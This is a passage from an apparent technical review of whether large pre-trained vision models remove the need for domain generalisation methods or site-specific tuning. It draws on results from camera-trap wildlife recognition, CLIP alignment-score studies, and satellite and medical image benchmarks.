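where E_updates is the energy the small network spends on tuning and deciding when to tune. In the 37-day WildFiT replay, this was about 33,000 joules. Animals arrived every 22.5 minutes on average, or about 2,400 times. A fixed network could therefore use an extra 14 joules per arrival before it became the more expensive choice. That is a generous allowance, since one prediction by the small network took 61 milliseconds at the 25-watt setting and so probably used no more than 1.5 joules. A device that classifies video all day would reach 2,400 pictures within minutes, and there a small tuned network has the advantage.

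The fixed network must also be accurate enough, which is the harder condition to meet. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* tested BioCLIP 2, a large network pre-trained on pictures of many species, without tuning it. Accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 of 546 cameras, leaving little room for updates to improve it. At another 162 cameras, accuracy was between 50% and 80%. The researchers did not run the network on small devices, so how much energy it would use there is unknown.

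On 20 of these cameras, ordinary fine-tuning on each site's past labelled pictures lowered average accuracy on pictures from the following period from 75.8% to 53.2%. Training a small set of added weights and correcting for rare species raised average accuracy to 82.2%.

It is also difficult to tell which cameras need updates. BioCLIP 2's average confidence was only moderately related to its accuracy at a site, and two simple rules for deciding when to update did about as well as random guessing. A team still needs some labelled pictures from the site to find out whether the network needs updating.

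## Do large pre-trained models change the comparison?

At many cameras, a team could use BioCLIP 2 without a generalisation method or any labelled photographs from the site. Pre-trained networks like this make the two approaches harder to distinguish, because pre-training adds a third body of data that hardly anybody has inspected. A network tuned only on clear photographs may cope with fog at the river bank because its pre-training data, from a web dataset such as LAION, already included foggy pictures.

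### What happens when the web data lack the target conditions?

In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimate that at least 7.9% of a LAION subset of 200 million pictures, or about 16 million, are drawings, paintings or other renditions. For ImageNet's training set, the figure is at least 0.4%. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand and trained a program to separate photographs from renditions. Researchers often test CLIP on renditions as if they were new to it.

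They then trained small CLIP networks from scratch on different mixtures of 57 million pictures each. The table gives the networks' average accuracy on test sets with pictures of the wrong kind removed.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

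Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training set contained none. The proportional loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million pictures, so more photographs alone would probably not close the gap. Photographs did help a little, since a network trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

### The alignment hypothesis

A picture can resemble something in the pre-training data and still be hard for the network, for example if the web caption never named the object. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, therefore measured how well the pre-trained network already connects a picture to its correct class name. CLIP turns both a picture I and a phrase T, such as "a photo of a bobcat", into lists of numbers. The *alignment score* is the cosine of the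 angle between the two lists:

$$s(I,T)=\frac{f_I(I)\cdot f_T(T)}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert}$$

The *alignment hypothesis* is that a network trained on the source data will classify a target picture correctly if and only if this score was high before that training. Teterwak and colleagues found that accuracy rose from almost zero for the lowest scores to nearly 100% for the highest. Similarity to the closest picture in LAION predicted accuracy much less well.

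They used the score to split five DomainBed datasets. They discarded pictures that scored below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and those that scored above 0.4, because these often contained the class name as written text. Pictures that scored between 0.15 and 0.21 formed the unfamiliar part, and those between 0.21 and 0.4 formed the familiar part. Every method started from the same CLIP network, pre-trained on 400 million LAION pictures, and was trained on complete source environments, so the split affected only the testing.

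In the table, CLIPood and MIRO keep the tuned network close to the original. MPA averages the weights over many training steps, as SWAD does. The last row is for a network trained on labelled pictures from all environments, including the target.

| Method | Familiar, five datasets | Unfamiliar, five datasets | Terra Incognita, familiar | Terra Incognita, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 36.8% | 4.5% |
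| Plain training | 71.1% | 47.0% | 42.0% | 16.5% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 42.9% | 16.0% |
| SWAD | 78.6% | 51.1% | 52.7% | 21.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 63.5% | 19.9% |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1% | 57.2% | 62.6% | 24.9% |
| Training with target labels | 91.0% | 75.8% | 93.4% | 83.2% |

All the generalisation methods did much worse on the unfamiliar part. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that these methods mainly rely on what the model learned in pre-training and learn few general features from the source data. Results on the familiar part support this conclusion. Plain training made CLIP eight points worse there, and much of the better methods' advantage came from avoiding that damage. CORAL, the only method in the comparison that looks for features common to all environments, did no better than plain training on either part.

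The conclusion is too strong for the unfamiliar part, where the best methods beat both plain training and untuned CLIP by about nine or ten points. Counts for PACS also show this difference. On familiar pictures, CLIPood corrected 70 of the untuned network's mistakes but introduced 179 new ones, while on unfamiliar pictures it corrected 62 and introduced 15. Training on the source data therefore helped where pre-training had left room for improvement.

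Lower accuracy on the unfamiliar part also comes partly from how the test splits the pictures. The score behind the split uses the correct label and the same network that the methods start from, so the unfamiliar part collects pictures that are hard for this network. These often show a small object in distracting surroundings. DINOv2, a network pre-trained on pictures without any text, also scored lower on the unfamiliar part of OfficeHome, with 58.9% against 87.4% on the familiar part when trained with MIRO and MPA. Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to similar web data, but the pictures may be hard for any network.

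Wrong labels also lower the scores. Among sampled pictures that scored between 0.15 and 0.20, 23% of those from Terra Incognita and 12% of those from OfficeHome had the wrong label. On the unfamiliar part of OfficeHome, even the network trained with target labels reached only 61.9%, two points below CLIPood.

Target labels made by far the largest difference on Terra Incognita, the camera-trap dataset. On familiar pictures there, CLIPood scored 30 points lower than training with target labels, and on unfamiliar ones 63 points lower. On the other four datasets, its average was within half a point of training with target labels on familiar pictures and about eight points lower on unfamiliar ones. The alignment score can't explain the 30-point gap, because those pictures count as familiar. One reason may be that the score doesn't include the other classes. A bobcat picture that scores 0.24 for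 "bobcat" and 0.26 for "cat" counts as familiar, yet CLIP classifies it as a cat.

### Early evidence from small training sets

Earlier work also raised doubts about CLIP on specialised pictures. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues trained networks on small subsets of the source data, with no labels from the target, and tested them on pictures from cameras (iWildCam) and a hospital (Camelyon17) absent from training. The training sets had about 1,400 to 26,000 pictures for iWildCam and 3,000 to 30,000 for Camelyon17.

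CLIP did better on ImageNet than networks pre-trained on ImageNet. With small training sets from iWildCam and Camelyon17, CLIP did worse than a network with the same architecture that was pre-trained only on ImageNet images, without their labels. No pre-trained network was best on all three tasks. Methods that improved robustness with the full source data often failed with less of it. On iWildCam, only WiSE-FT significantly improved CLIP's robustness.

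### Wildlife: general models, specialists and regional tuning

CLIP dates from 2021, and much larger *multimodal models* can now give written answers to questions about pictures. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues, September 2026) compared four small multimodal models with BioCLIP, a 2024 network pre-trained on labelled pictures of living things. Each model had to choose among 96 species. On cropped camera-trap pictures, BioCLIP scored 71.0% and the best multimodal model, Qwen3-VL 8B, scored 32.0%, although BioCLIP is more than 20 times smaller.

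Part of this gap may exist because the multimodal models were compressed to fit small devices. BioCLIP also had no training on the test cameras, so its lead shows the value of specialised pre-training but is not direct evidence about target fine-tuning. Its accuracy was still 18 points lower on camera-trap pictures than on clear photographs, similar to the best multimodal model's 22-point drop.

Tuning for a region is closer to the river-bank team's situation. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) adapted DeepFaune, an open classifier of European wildlife, to 28 British classes using 42,719 labelled animal pictures. The test, published in October 2026, used 20,212 pictures from a separate citizen-science project, excluding every sequence that overlapped with the training archive. The tuned network classified 88.8% of them correctly, compared with 56.5% for the latest general version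 of DeepFaune and 59.0% for Google's global SpeciesNet.

Nearly all of that lead came from differences between the class lists. DeepFaune labels any squirrel "squirrel", which counts as wrong when the correct answer is "red squirrel". With labels as coarse as DeepFaune's, the untuned network scored 91.4%, 2.6 points more than the tuned one. The untuned network had a newer pre-trained base, and when Fergus applied the same tuning to that base, the difference shrank to 0.8 points.

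Tuning was worthwhile because British conservationists need to tell red squirrels, which are protected, from grey ones, which are invasive. With the labels, the network learned new distinctions but gained little accuracy on the old ones. Tuning on a tenth of the labels, about 150 per class, worked about as well on the new pictures as using them all. One such run took 22 minutes on a single graphics processor.

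Labels from the site itself can improve results further, but only with a suitable method. In March 2026, *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* trained BioCLIP 2 on labelled pictures from every period of each camera's record, so the training data covered the test conditions. Ordinary fine-tuning still did worse than no tuning at 214 of 546 cameras. The researchers attribute this to the shortage of pictures of rare species, since two species account for about 71% of the pictures at a typical camera. Correcting for this imbalance and training only a small set of added weights did better than no tuning at 474 cameras.

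On eight cameras with more than a year of pictures, BioCLIP 2 averaged 76.2% without tuning. Site-specific tuning lowered the average to 73.1% when updates stopped after the first quarter of each record, but raised it to 84.9% when they continued to the end. A team that judged the tuning by its first few months would have abandoned it too early.

### Satellite and medical pictures

Class names have a different limitation with satellite images. *Zero-Shot Multi-Spectral Learning* (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 on EuroSAT in September 2025 without any training examples. The model could not separate "annual crop" from "permanent crop" because the names do not describe how either looks from above. Adding data from other wavelengths of light raised accuracy by about three points, but the model was still clearly less accurate than fine-tuned classifiers, which score above 90%.

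Tuning a large model for a specialised field can still leave it weak when conditions change. According to *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (2026), several multimodal models tuned on satellite pictures beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, on two benchmarks. But the specialised models found EuroSAT, whose pictures have lower resolution, particularly hard. GPT-4o did best on EuroSAT among the closed commercial models.

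*Lost in the Hype* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 open medical multimodal models with 23 conventional image classifiers. The tasks were to identify breast cancer in ultrasound images, COVID-19 in CT scans and pneumonia in chest X-rays, using datasets of 746 to 5,856 images. The multimodal models struggled to match even the average conventional classifier, despite having had far more pre-training.

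To find out why, Zhu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the features from each layer of the multimodal models. Sometimes the part that processes the picture produced poor features. In other cases, the language part lost information from the picture features, or the written answer did not match the information in the last layer. Fine-tuning did not reliably fix these problems, and on the X-rays it sometimes made the visual features worse. A team with labelled data may therefore do better to train a small classifier on a large model's visual features than to tune the model to answer in words.

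### How quickly these scores go out of date

Some of the gap between multimodal models and trained classifiers comes from errors in the test labels. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled 31,250 ImageNet pictures. With the old labels, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 76.4% and the best trained classifier, EVA-02, scored 90.1%. With the new ones, GPT-4o rose to 82.4% and EVA-02 stayed at 90.0%, so the gap shrank from almost 14 points to under eight. Classifiers trained on ImageNet had learned some of its labelling errors, and the old labels counted those errors as correct answers.

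The question format also affects measured accuracy. Kisel and colleagues found that offering four possible answers inflates accuracy compared with choosing among all 1,000 classes. Replacing random wrong answers with easily confused ones lowered accuracy by 10 to 15%. Most published comparisons on specialised images have not corrected their labels or questions in this way.

The models have also improved since. In March 2026, *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reported moderate accuracy for GPT-5 on brain tumours and tissue slides, and a considerable improvement over earlier models on mammograms. By October, *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra performed strongly at judging whether two scans of a patient line up. Earlier models had done poorly when they saw one scan only as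 outlines drawn over the other, and even GPT-6 Astra, without examples, reliably detected only large errors in that format. Checking whether scans line up is a different task from diagnosing disease, but given this progress, results for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 may no longer hold for the best models.

### Has scale solved the problem or hidden it?

The strongest evidence that scale has made special generalisation methods unnecessary comes from PACS. In experiments by Teterwak and colleagues, untuned CLIP scored 97.0% on it, close to the 97.2% of a network trained with target labels. CORAL, starting from the same CLIP network, scored 83.2%. Collecting training pictures that include sketches had achieved more than years of work on learning to recognise sketches from photographs. For a team that needs to classify foggy photographs, it doesn't matter if the network learned about fog from the web.

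Mayilvahanan and colleagues interpret the same success as a sign that the tests no longer measure how well networks handle new conditions. A network pre-trained on captioned sketches has seen something close to labelled target data, since a caption often names the object. Its accuracy on sketches is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in conditions that the web does not cover. When they removed the renditions from training, accuracy fell to levels like those of older ImageNet networks, and they conclude that the original problem remains unsolved. The drop in accuracy on LAION-C, whose distortions are rare on the web, also supports this conclusion.

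These readings conflict only if web pictures cover the conditions that a classifier will meet. Web pictures cover common weather and artistic styles well, but probably not night-time infrared pictures from one river bank or slides from a hospital with its own stain. The argument for scale is much weaker in those cases.

Teterwak and colleagues expect that there will always be pre-trained networks that fail under specialised conditions, so they call for better generalisation methods. But their own camera-trap results are at least as good a reason to collect labels.
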